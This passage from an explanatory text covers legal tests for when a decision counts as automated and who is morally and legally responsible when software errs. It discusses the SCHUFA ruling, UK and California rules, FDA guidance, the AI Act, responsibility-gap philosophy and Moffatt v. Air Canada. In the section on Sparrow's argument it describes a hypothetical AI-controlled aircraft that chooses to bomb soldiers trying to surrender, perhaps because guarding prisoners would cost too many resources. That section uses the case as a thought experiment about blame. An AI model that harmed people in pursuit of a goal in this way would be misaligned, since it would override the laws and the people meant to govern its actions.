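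A system could help patients apply their own priorities by asking what they want and recommending a treatment on that basis, perhaps better than a hurried doctor would. But an insurer deciding whether to pay for the operation, or a hospital deciding who gets a scarce organ, also has to weigh one patient's interests against other people's, as with restricted antibiotics, and a system's high score on diagnosis doesn't help with that.

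## When the law counts a decision as automated

When a Cigna doctor signed a refusal after about a second, the doctor had formally made the decision. Whether it also counts as the doctor's decision in law can matter a lot to the patient, because several laws give people extra rights only when a machine decides. These may include the right to find out how the system works or to have a person look at the case again. An organisation may be able to avoid the duties that come with these rights by adding a reviewer, so the protection patients get depends heavily on how much the reviewer has to do.

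### A credit score that was itself the decision

The best-known rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

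The word "solely" seems to make these protections easy to avoid. Wilson and colleagues point out that most AI systems in use probably have some human involvement, so the people those systems affect could lose the protections.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, made that way out much narrower. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

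The Court held that the score could itself be the decision. The regulation doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and the Court thought the word broad enough to cover the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that software produced the score. To decide whether the score affected OQ significantly enough, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

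In terms of the four functions above, SCHUFA only analysed information, and the bank selected. The Court still treated SCHUFA's scoring as a decision because the bank's selection nearly always followed from it. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection, because if only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have done so because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

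Under the ruling, Article 22 prohibits credit scores only when they are used in this way and none of the exceptions applies. The prohibition takes effect even if nobody objects. The German court seriously doubted whether Germany's law on scoring provided an exception, because that law covered the use of scores but not their creation.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that it made no difference whether bank staff took part, because they followed the score almost every time. This is a sensible reading, but a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that nobody checked. Careful staff would also refuse almost everyone with a low score if almost none of those applicants could repay. To find out whether a bank relies on the score, a court would have to look at what else its staff considered. The Court of Justice didn't need to do this because, as Verfassungsblog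 (2023) notes, it accepted the German court's description of how lenders behave.

The law is also less clear when a bank calculates the score itself. Most of the Court's reasoning still applies, but the worry about a gap doesn't, because the bank can explain its own score.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. This would make automated refusals easier to justify but would not change what "solely" means, so the SCHUFA ruling would still matter. The proposal would need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and it is separate from the EU AI Act changes that took effect in July 2026.

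### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

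The word "meaningful" rules out at least some token signatures. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide that London's local-government technology office produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that a review also be timely and competent. But the Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend or what they must look at. A minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, listing cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement, and could use them to either exclude or accept 15-second reviews.

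The Act also changed the rules for decisions that count as automated. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that this change removed the general right not to have computers make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. That restriction now applies mainly to decisions using especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In other cases, an organisation can usually automate the decision if it tells the person about it and lets them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

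The intelligence services have a looser test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Giving an officer time to veto a decision would therefore make it count as partly human, even if the officer never looked at the screen. The police must meet the stricter test. They can skip the usual safeguards for some reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

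### California's three requirements for a reviewer

California's rules describe the reviewer's job in more detail. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. The definition of human involvement, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision.

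Earlier drafts covered much more. According to the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*, a 2023 draft included any system that even partly facilitated human decisions, and the 2024 draft included systems whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision. The 2024 draft would probably have covered a bank that relied heavily on a credit score, even if its officers also read the file.

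The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) used two spreadsheet examples to show when software replaces human decision-making. A business was replacing it if it used a spreadsheet to find what its best managers had in common, and then promoted junior staff with the same characteristics. A manager who used a spreadsheet to add up evaluation scores, and then considered the totals when choosing whom to promote, was still making the decision. The agency later deleted its examples, but these two were helpful because they show that the classification of the same software can depend on whether the software or a person makes the selection.

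The California Privacy Protection Agency says in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) that it narrowed its definition of automated decision-making technology to make the rules simpler for businesses and closer to those elsewhere. It also removed insurance and criminal justice from the list of significant decisions, but kept lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. By 1 January 2027, businesses must start telling people beforehand that they use the technology, explaining its logic on request, and generally letting people opt out, although they can sometimes offer an appeal to a person instead.

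### One recommendation or a list

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs a similar line to decide which clinical software to regulate as a medical device. Since 2016, American law has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, and must work from ordinary medical information. It must also support or provide recommendations to a health professional (the third criterion) and let that professional independently review the basis for them (the fourth).

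Under the 2022 version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, its guidance on these criteria, software could meet the third criterion if it offered a list of treatments, even one ranked from best to worst, but not if it gave one specific treatment or a risk score for a particular disease. The FDA's reason was automation bias, because it thought a doctor who sees only one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information.

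This puts the line between levels 3 and 4 of the ten-level scale. Gentamicin software could escape regulation if it showed three doses, but not if it recommended only 320 mg. But a tired doctor may simply choose the first item on a ranked list. The law firm Frier Levitt reports the common criticism that the rule made developers add artificial choices where clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. These would be much like the pseudo-choices that Faas and colleagues warned about.

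The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced the earlier guidance in January, keeps the rule that software giving a single recommendation fails the third criterion. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the requirements for devices.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". Developers are left to judge when there is only one reasonable option, and that judgment can depend on values. In the earlier gentamicin example, the choice between 320 mg and 240 mg depended on the weight given to kidney damage. Both doses seem clinically appropriate, so software that recommends only one of them arguably shouldn't benefit from the new policy. Yet one of the FDA's examples is software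 that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. In the earlier MYCIN session, the program rated two drug combinations as equivalent, which suggests there is often more than one reasonable answer.

The 2026 guidance is stricter about urgent decisions. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA staff members Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that urgency no longer counts under the third criterion but still does under the fourth, because a doctor in a hurry can't review the basis for a recommendation. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few ordinary measurements can benefit from the new policy, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. MYCIN's advice on meningitis would probably fail for the same reason, even though its WHY and HOW commands did much of what the fourth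 criterion requires.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The tests so far determine which decisions or software get extra regulation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires human oversight of every AI system that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and the requirement applies even if a person makes the final decision.

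Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. They must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

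Awareness of automation bias probably helps a little. In Skitka's second experiment, students who had learned about it followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. So a bank could train its officers as the Act suggests and still have them approve many wrong refusals. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and Wilson and colleagues say the legal meaning of effective oversight isn't clear yet.

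These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### The same loan refusal under each rule

Suppose someone applies for a loan of €10,000. A credit agency's software gives them a low score, and the lender's software recommends refusing. A loan officer reads only the score and the recommendation, and confirms the refusal after 15 seconds. The officer understands the score and has the authority to approve the loan anyway. Officers at this lender confirm 99% of recommended refusals.

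Now suppose that the officer instead spends ten minutes on the applicant's payslips and bank statements, but that officers still confirm 99% of recommended refusals. The table shows how each rule would probably apply. (The FDA doesn't regulate loans, so its row applies the reasoning of its guidance by analogy.)

| Rule | 15-second sign-off | Ten-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Automated, because the score settles almost every refusal | Unclear, because the officers may have reached the same answer independently |
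| UK | Probably automated | Probably not automated |
| California | Automated, because the officer considered no other relevant information | Not automated |
| FDA's approach | Regulated, unless refusal is the only appropriate option | The same |
| EU, Article 14 | Oversight duties apply from December 2027 | The same |

Even when laws agree that a decision is automated, the consequences can differ. After the 15-second sign-off, an EU applicant can ask the credit agency to explain the score, and both the agency and the lender need an exception to use automation. A UK lender can generally go ahead if it offers the safeguards and doesn't use especially sensitive data. In California, the applicant would have a right to notice and an explanation, and could usually opt out. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by the federal law on financial privacy, so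 these rules may not apply to many ordinary bank loans.

If the officer had no authority to approve the loan, even a ten-minute review would fail California's test. The 15-second review might pass if the lender could argue that the score already accounted for everything relevant, because the officer has to consider other information only if it is relevant.

### Real review or a signature

The UK and California tests give lenders some reason to review decisions properly, because a careful review can exempt them from further duties. But lenders also have a reason to do the cheapest review that passes. If a lender refuses 10,000 applications a year and pays its officers €40 an hour, 15-second reviews take about 42 hours and cost about €1,700, while ten-minute reviews take about 1,670 hours and cost about €67,000. A lender that can get the short review accepted as meaningful therefore saves about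 €65,000 a year, and applicants lose both their extra rights and a proper check. Green warned about this kind of loophole.

California's test is the harder of the two to pass with a signature alone, because it specifies what the reviewer must know, examine and be able to change. Even so, a lender could train its officers, show them the payslips and authorise them to overrule the software, and they might still press "confirm" without reading. The rule requires them to analyse the information, but a regulator can check training records much more easily than it can check whether officers did the analysis.

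The SCHUFA ruling is better protection against token signatures, because adding a signature doesn't change how often the lender follows the score. But careful review may not help a lender either, if courts treat a high rate of agreement as proof that the score decided. A lender could then protect itself by having officers occasionally overrule the software, whether or not it was wrong. That would make some decisions worse without giving anyone a better explanation.

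It may be better for a lender to accept that its refusals are automated and offer a serious review to anyone who asks. If 5% of the 10,000 applicants asked, officers could spend half an hour on each case for a total of 250 hours, or €10,000 a year. Each of those applicants would get three times as much attention as in a ten-minute review of every case, at less than a sixth of the total cost. But the other 95% would get no check, and as with the insurance appeals described earlier, many people with good grounds for complaint never make one. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining refusals would show how many of those applicants had good grounds.

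The FDA's rule on urgent decisions seems to have the best incentives. When a doctor has no time to check a recommendation, the FDA doesn't count the doctor as a safeguard and regulates the software. Credit regulators could apply the same principle by letting lenders rely on human review only if the lenders can show that it works. Regulators could have lenders mix 100 test applications with obvious errors, such as a missing digit in someone's income, into the loan officers' queue. If the officers confirmed 90 of the software's mistaken refusals, the regulator could treat all the lender's refusals as automated, however long the officers had spent on them.

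## Who is morally responsible for a machine's choice

A hospital can meet every legal test for human involvement and still give a patient the wrong dose. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is morally to blame when that happens.

Suppose software recommends doses of gentamicin on a ward, and a pump gives each dose once a nurse approves it. After a thousand correct recommendations in a row, the software recommends 320 mg for a patient whose kidneys began to fail during the night. It estimates kidney function from the latest blood test, which can take a day or more to reveal a sudden failure. The patient had passed hardly any urine, which was an earlier sign, but the night staff recorded this on a chart that the software doesn't use. The nurse approves the dose, which is twice what the patient can safely take, and the patient suffers lasting kidney damage.

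### Control and knowledge

On most accounts of moral responsibility, a person is responsible for what happened only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, add that ignorance or lack of control excuses a person only if they aren't to blame for it.

The nurse had some control, because saying no would have stopped the pump. It is harder to say whether the nurse knew enough. Software that is wrong 0.3% of the time has only about a 5% chance of getting through a thousand doses without a mistake, so the nurse had good evidence that mistakes were rare. Spending five minutes checking each of those doses would have taken 83 hours and found nothing. But a low average error rate is weak evidence that the software is right about a patient with an unusual warning sign.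 A nurse who had emptied the patient's urine bag that morning, and understood what so little urine meant, deserves some of the blame. If the sign was only on a chart that nurses don't normally read before approving a dose, the nurse probably has a good excuse.

Lang and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant but an AI system with a better record is confident that it is benign. The radiologist, who has wrongly disagreed with the system before, defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Lang and colleagues think it would be unfair to give the radiologist all the blame, and they doubt that asking more people for second opinions will help for long if AI keeps improving. They may be right about opinions, but a biopsy would provide new evidence. Even if the system's answer lowers the chance of cancer to 10%,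 a biopsy may well be worth doing, because missing a cancer is so much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. So the radiologist could reasonably accept that the AI was probably right and still be wrong not to recommend one. Similarly, a nurse with any suspicion about the kidneys could have held the dose and asked for another blood test.

The hospital chose the software, the staff who approve its recommendations and how much time they have to do it. It could have known that some patient would be harmed, though not that it would be this one. If the ward's software is wrong once in 1,000 doses and the hospital gives 50,000 doses a year, it should expect about 50 wrong recommendations. Knowing this gives the hospital a duty to prepare for them, for example by measuring the drug in patients' blood after the first dose.

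The designers controlled which facts the software used. A pharmacist could have told them that the blood test lags behind sudden kidney failure, so they have little excuse for relying on it alone without a warning. They would have a much better excuse if careful testing could not have found the cause of the error.

The software selected the dose, which counts as a decision by Moor's standard. But it can't understand why harming a patient matters or answer for the harm, so most philosophers conclude that it isn't morally responsible.

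### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a situation in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would create such gaps. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict how it will behave.
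2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it follows, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
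4. Supervision often can't make up for this, because the machine has more information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow.
5. So nobody has enough control over some of the things such machines do, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

The second step applies even to simple products. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasted this with a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will reduce average waiting times. In Matthias's view, a good average doesn't settle who is responsible for this particular wait, just as a thousand correct doses wouldn't settle who is responsible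 for a wrong one.

Matthias also considered having an expert check each result. One of his examples was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist, but if every such place had an expert to check the results, nobody would need the program. The nurse's position is slightly different because somebody is there to check, but Bainbridge's doubts about asking people to check a computer that outperforms them still apply.

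The third step applies to fewer machines than one might think, because developers can train a system, stop it from learning further, and test that fixed version before anyone uses it. They could have tested the dosing software on patients with sudden kidney failure. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that even a system that never learns can leave responsibility unclear, because so many people contribute to it. Coleman's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this "problem of many hands" in which the programmer made the mistake but the user's action caused the harm, so neither fully fits the usual idea of someone at fault.

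The argument is weakest at its last step. A dog owner can't predict whom a dangerous dog will bite, but is still responsible for letting it loose. Likewise, a hospital that can't predict a particular error may be responsible for using software it hadn't tested, or for giving nurses too little time. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its product without proper warnings, but treats that as a separate point. This concession seems to damage his argument more than he allows, because many harms that look like nobody's fault when they happen result from somebody's earlier carelessness.

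The argument is strongest when everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did harm. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think society can sometimes accept this, just as bridges occasionally collapse although nobody was careless. Their condition is that the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people still disagree about what it means for AI. This is a good reply about new kinds of system, but it is less convincing about drug-dosing software, since a hospital can measure how often doctors and nurses make mistakes with and without it.

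### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a more demanding version of the argument. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and a human pilot who did this would face war crime charges.

Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they didn't program. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer accepted some risk by sending the aircraft, as an officer does when firing artillery that may land off target. But Sparrow thought that the more the machine really chooses its own targets,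 the less fair it is to blame the officer. The machine itself isn't suitable because punishment has to make the guilty party suffer, and no machine in the foreseeable future will suffer in a way that matters morally.

Sparrow added that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He therefore concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would only postpone the problem, because armies that wait for approval would lose to faster ones. Approval doesn't fully solve the problem in the meantime either, since a pilot who fires because a computer labelled an aircraft hostile is depending on the computer to identify the target correctly, much as the Patriot crews did.

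Sparrow compared these machines to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be responsible for them. This comparison seems to count against his conclusion. Most people would blame a commander who sends children into battle more than one who sends adults, because the commander knows the children aren't mature enough to be trusted with those choices. Sparrow could answer that people blame the commander for using children, not for each killing. But if the commander could foresee unlawful killings, it is hard to see why the commander should escape blame for them.

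The argument also doesn't carry over easily to hospitals. Patients often accept small risks for better treatment, including side effects nobody can predict or prevent, whereas an enemy soldier never agreed to risk an unjust death. A gap in blame that would rule out a weapon might therefore be tolerable in dosing software, if the software harms fewer patients than the alternative and patients know they are taking the risk.

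### Blame, explanation, compensation and prevention

So far "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame", but the patient's family may want other things too. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) reports a classification from a European Commission study of self-driving vehicles. It distinguishes four things that can be missing: blame, an explanation, compensation and a duty to prevent harm. The table applies these distinctions to the case of the wrong dose.

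| What is missing | What could supply it | What the family may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | An inquiry that identifies a careless decision | Money for dialysis |
| Explanation | A record of the tests and data behind the dose | Any assurance that other patients are safe |
| Compensation | Insurance that pays without proof of fault | The reason it happened |
| A duty to prevent harm | A named person with the power to suspend the software | Any remedy for the harm already done |

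These gaps can affect one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can legitimately avoid blame have less incentive to make a system safer. Paying every victim automatically could have a similar effect if nobody then looks for the cause. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also distinguish the explanations people owe one another from those that public bodies owe to citizens. The first kind is missing when a doctor can't explain a diagnosis to a patient, and the second when a public agency buys software from a company that won't disclose how it works.

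Lang and colleagues propose that the people involved voluntarily take responsibility for some things that aren't their fault. Hospitals and their staff would explain recommendations to patients and make amends for past harm, while developers would anticipate errors and correct them. Lang and colleagues think refusing would be wrong, though not blameworthy, because all of these people chose to use or sell a system they knew would make mistakes they couldn't foresee.

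Sharing the work like this is sensible and much fairer than leaving everything to the nurse, but it fills some gaps better than others. A hospital can pay for dialysis whether or not it was at fault. But it may be unable to give an explanation it has promised. Lang and colleagues themselves say that with an opaque system nobody can determine what caused a particular wrong diagnosis. The hospital could at least explain why it adopted the software, how often the software errs and what checks were in place. Some families would find that more useful than a technical account of the error, though others would reasonably see it as avoiding the question.

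### Meaningful human control

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two conditions, tracking and tracing. Having a person present, or even able to press a button, isn't enough for meaningful control. But the person in control may be far from the machine when it acts, so a system can sometimes meet both conditions without anyone approving each action.

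*Tracking* means that the system responds to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people and to the facts those reasons depend on, so its behaviour would change to match if those facts were importantly different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow. Most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

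The dosing software fails this condition in a similar way. The nurse cares how well the kidneys are working now, but the software responds to a blood test that may be out of date. The difference doesn't matter for patients with stable kidneys. If one patient in 2,000 has sudden kidney failure, there is about a 61% chance that a thousand patients in a row will include none. The software could therefore have a perfect record over a thousand patients even if it would get every case of sudden kidney failure wrong. The hospital would learn much more about this danger by testing the software on 50 past patients whose kidneys failed suddenly than on another thousand ordinary patients.

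*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person's responsibility may come from an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is responsible for having decided to drink before driving.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that knowledge and responsibility can end up with different people. Programmers may know a system's limits but think its use is someone else's business, while users accept responsibility but overestimate the system. This could easily happen on the ward. If the developers knew that the blood test lags and the nurse didn't, then nobody met the tracing condition, even though a nurse approved every dose. Users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do their job properly, and designers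 have a duty to make that check possible. A warning on the approval screen to look at the patient's urine output would have helped with both duties. Training also has to make people feel responsible, which may be difficult if their choice is nominal, as it was for the drone supervisors who had only one option.

This account is more useful for designing a system than for assigning blame afterwards. If tracking fails because the developers were careless, they are probably to blame. But no system responds correctly to every relevant fact, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a threshold for how reliable a system must be. A system above that threshold will still make mistakes, some of which may be nobody's fault. People can also disagree about which reasons the system should respond to. One hospital might want its software to protect the kidneys above all, and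 another to cure as many infections as possible.

### Supervisors, group agents and the denial of a gap

Sven Nyholm argues, in Danaher's summary, that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, just as they can for human subordinates, even if they don't control what immediately causes the harm. Nyholm imagines an adult who plans a bank robbery and supervises a child who does most of the work. The child may act with some independence, but the adult is responsible. Nyholm therefore suggests asking who sets a machine's goals, who can stop it, who monitors it and who understands how it works, rather than whether anyone is responsible for it.

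On the ward, these questions have different answers. The nurse can stop one dose, the hospital can stop using the software, and the developers can change it. Usually only the hospital sees results from thousands of patients. Asking these questions is a good way to find whose conduct needs examining, and it suggests that they will mostly not be nurses. But supervision makes people responsible only to the extent that they can do it effectively, and Matthias disputes that they can. Nyholm also co-wrote the paper about the radiologist, which accepts that opaque medical AI can create responsibility gaps.

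Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher reports the central argument, if we can trace responsibility for a harm to a person, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable object of blame either, then the demand to blame someone was a mistake, and there is still no gap. This is persuasive about blame. When a careful hospital uses well-tested software and an error that nobody could have foreseen harms a patient, the harm may simply be an accident. But the argument would be a poor answer to a family asking for dialysis costs or for changes to the software, because those requests don't depend on anyone having been at fault.

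Tigard also thinks it may be appropriate to hold some machines responsible in some ways. The philosopher Christian List compares some AI systems to *group agents* such as companies. People hold a company responsible for a decision even when no single employee intended it, so perhaps they could treat a sufficiently capable AI system similarly. The comparison suggests that some kinds of responsibility may not require a human mind. However, a company has money to pay compensation and staff who can apologise, explain its decisions and change its policies. The dosing software has neither. Holding it responsible would not help the patient, and might encourage the hospital to stop looking for its own mistakes. A future system that understood criticism, could explain its decisions and controlled funds to compensate its victims would be a much better candidate.

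In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue that much of this dispute repeats an older one about what responsibility is. On one view, certain facts about a person, such as their control and knowledge, make them responsible, and we should blame them only if those facts hold. On the other, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, our practices of resenting, blaming and forgiving one another determine what responsibility is. Of the seven authors Oimann and Tollon examined, all who believed in a responsibility gap held the first view.

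This helps explain why the two sides often argue about different questions, though seven authors is a small sample. On the first view, the main question is whether the nurse could have known about the kidneys, while on the second, we ask whether the family's resentment of the nurse would be fitting. The word "fitting" matters because people's reactions can be unfair. The extra blame for the bank employee who worked with an AI may be an example, and nobody could object to it if whatever most people felt were automatically right.

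### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a person who had little control over a system is wrongly blamed for its failure. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only whether the signal to close it had been sent. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

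The nurse could easily become a moral crumple zone, because the nurse's name is on the approval, while the decision to rely on the blood test may be recorded in the minutes of a design meeting held years earlier at another company. But blame for a machine's failure is sometimes fair. A good test is to ask what other competent nurses would have done with the same screen and the same amount of time. If 19 out of 20 would also have approved the dose, the arrangement is probably at fault, but if most would have noticed the empty urine bag, this nurse was careless.

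Blaming the nurse unfairly also makes it harder to prevent further errors. Suppose nurses catch 10 of the 50 wrong doses the hospital expects the software to recommend each year, and approve the other 40. Disciplining the nurses who approved them wouldn't change the software, which would recommend about 50 more wrong doses the following year. Nurses might catch a few more of these, but they might also delay many correct doses for fear of being punished.

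### Agency laundering

An organisation can also escape blame by blaming the machine. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this *agency laundering*. The organisation gives a technology some role in a decision, presents the technology as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable, and so obscures its own responsibility when asked to account for the result. One of their examples is the school district in Houston, Texas, which scored teachers using a private company's secret method and relied on the scores when deciding whom to dismiss.

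Laundering differs from a responsibility gap because somebody is responsible but avoids answering for it. A hospital that says "nobody could have predicted this" may be describing a real gap, or it may have ignored three earlier warnings about patients with failing kidneys. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing its records, so organisations can exploit the idea of a responsibility gap whether or not such gaps exist. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci would reject the hospital's excuse in either case, because he holds that delegating a task doesn't reduce one's responsibility for it.

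Computers are particularly easy to blame. According to the article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is partly because they are often the immediate cause of harm, and partly because they do work for which a person used to be responsible. Once people have blamed the computer, they may see no need to investigate anything else.

The hospital could launder its agency and use the nurse as a moral crumple zone at the same time. It might tell the family that independent tests had found the software highly accurate and that a qualified nurse had approved the dose. Both statements would be true, but the hospital would have omitted that it gave nurses 15 seconds to approve each dose and left urine output off the screen.

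Using software and citing its accuracy isn't laundering in itself. Suppose the hospital had found that doctors working without the software ordered 200 wrong doses a year, compared with the 40 that get past the nurses now. If the hospital published those figures, named the manager who can suspend the software and answered questions about the patients the software still harms, it would be defending its own decision openly. The family could then ask why the hospital hadn't tested the software on patients whose kidneys fail suddenly, and the manager would have to answer.

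## Who is legally liable for a machine's choice

The wrong dose damaged the patient's kidneys. The patient may need years of dialysis, and someone has to pay for it. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. The details vary by country, but the patient could usually try the claims in the table.

| Claim | What the patient must prove | What the software makes harder to prove |
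|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the nurse | The nurse took less care than a reasonable nurse would, and this caused the damage | That a reasonable nurse would have refused the dose |
| Employer's liability for the nurse | The nurse was negligent while doing the job | The same, because the claim needs a negligent employee |
| Negligence by the hospital | The hospital chose, tested or supervised the software carelessly, and this caused the damage | That more care would have prevented this error |
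| Defective product | The software was defective, and the defect caused the damage | What the defect was, when only the maker knows how the software works |

### Negligence by the nurse or the hospital

In a negligence claim, the court compares the nurse with a reasonably careful nurse in the same position. Most careful nurses would trust software that had made a thousand correct recommendations, so having followed it is a strong defence. Courts can decide that a whole profession's normal practice is careless, but that is a much harder case to win. It therefore becomes harder to show that relying on a machine was negligent as more people rely on it.

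The patient also has to show that the harm probably wouldn't have happened if the nurse had been careful. Suppose the nurse carelessly skipped the urine chart, but 60% of nurses who read such a chart still approve the software's dose because of automation bias. Reading the chart would then have prevented the harm only 40% of the time, so the claim might fail. A court might avoid this result by asking what a reasonable nurse would have done after reading the chart, regardless of what most nurses do.

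Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, even if the managers did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. It helps patients because a hospital has more money than a nurse. But software isn't an employee, so if the pump had given the dose without anyone's approval, there might be no negligent employee whose mistake the hospital had to pay for. The patient would then have to prove that the hospital itself was careless, for example by never testing the software on patients with sudden kidney failure. Most of the evidence for that would be in the hospital's records.

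### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its software in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before a British Columbia tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the website, the airline didn't give this reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

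Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

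The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada had offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked. The case was also unusually easy to prove because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, which clearly contradicted the airline's policy, so nobody needed to find out why the chatbot had given it. A patient would find it harder to show that 320 mg was the wrong dose, or that the dose rather than the illness damaged the kidneys.

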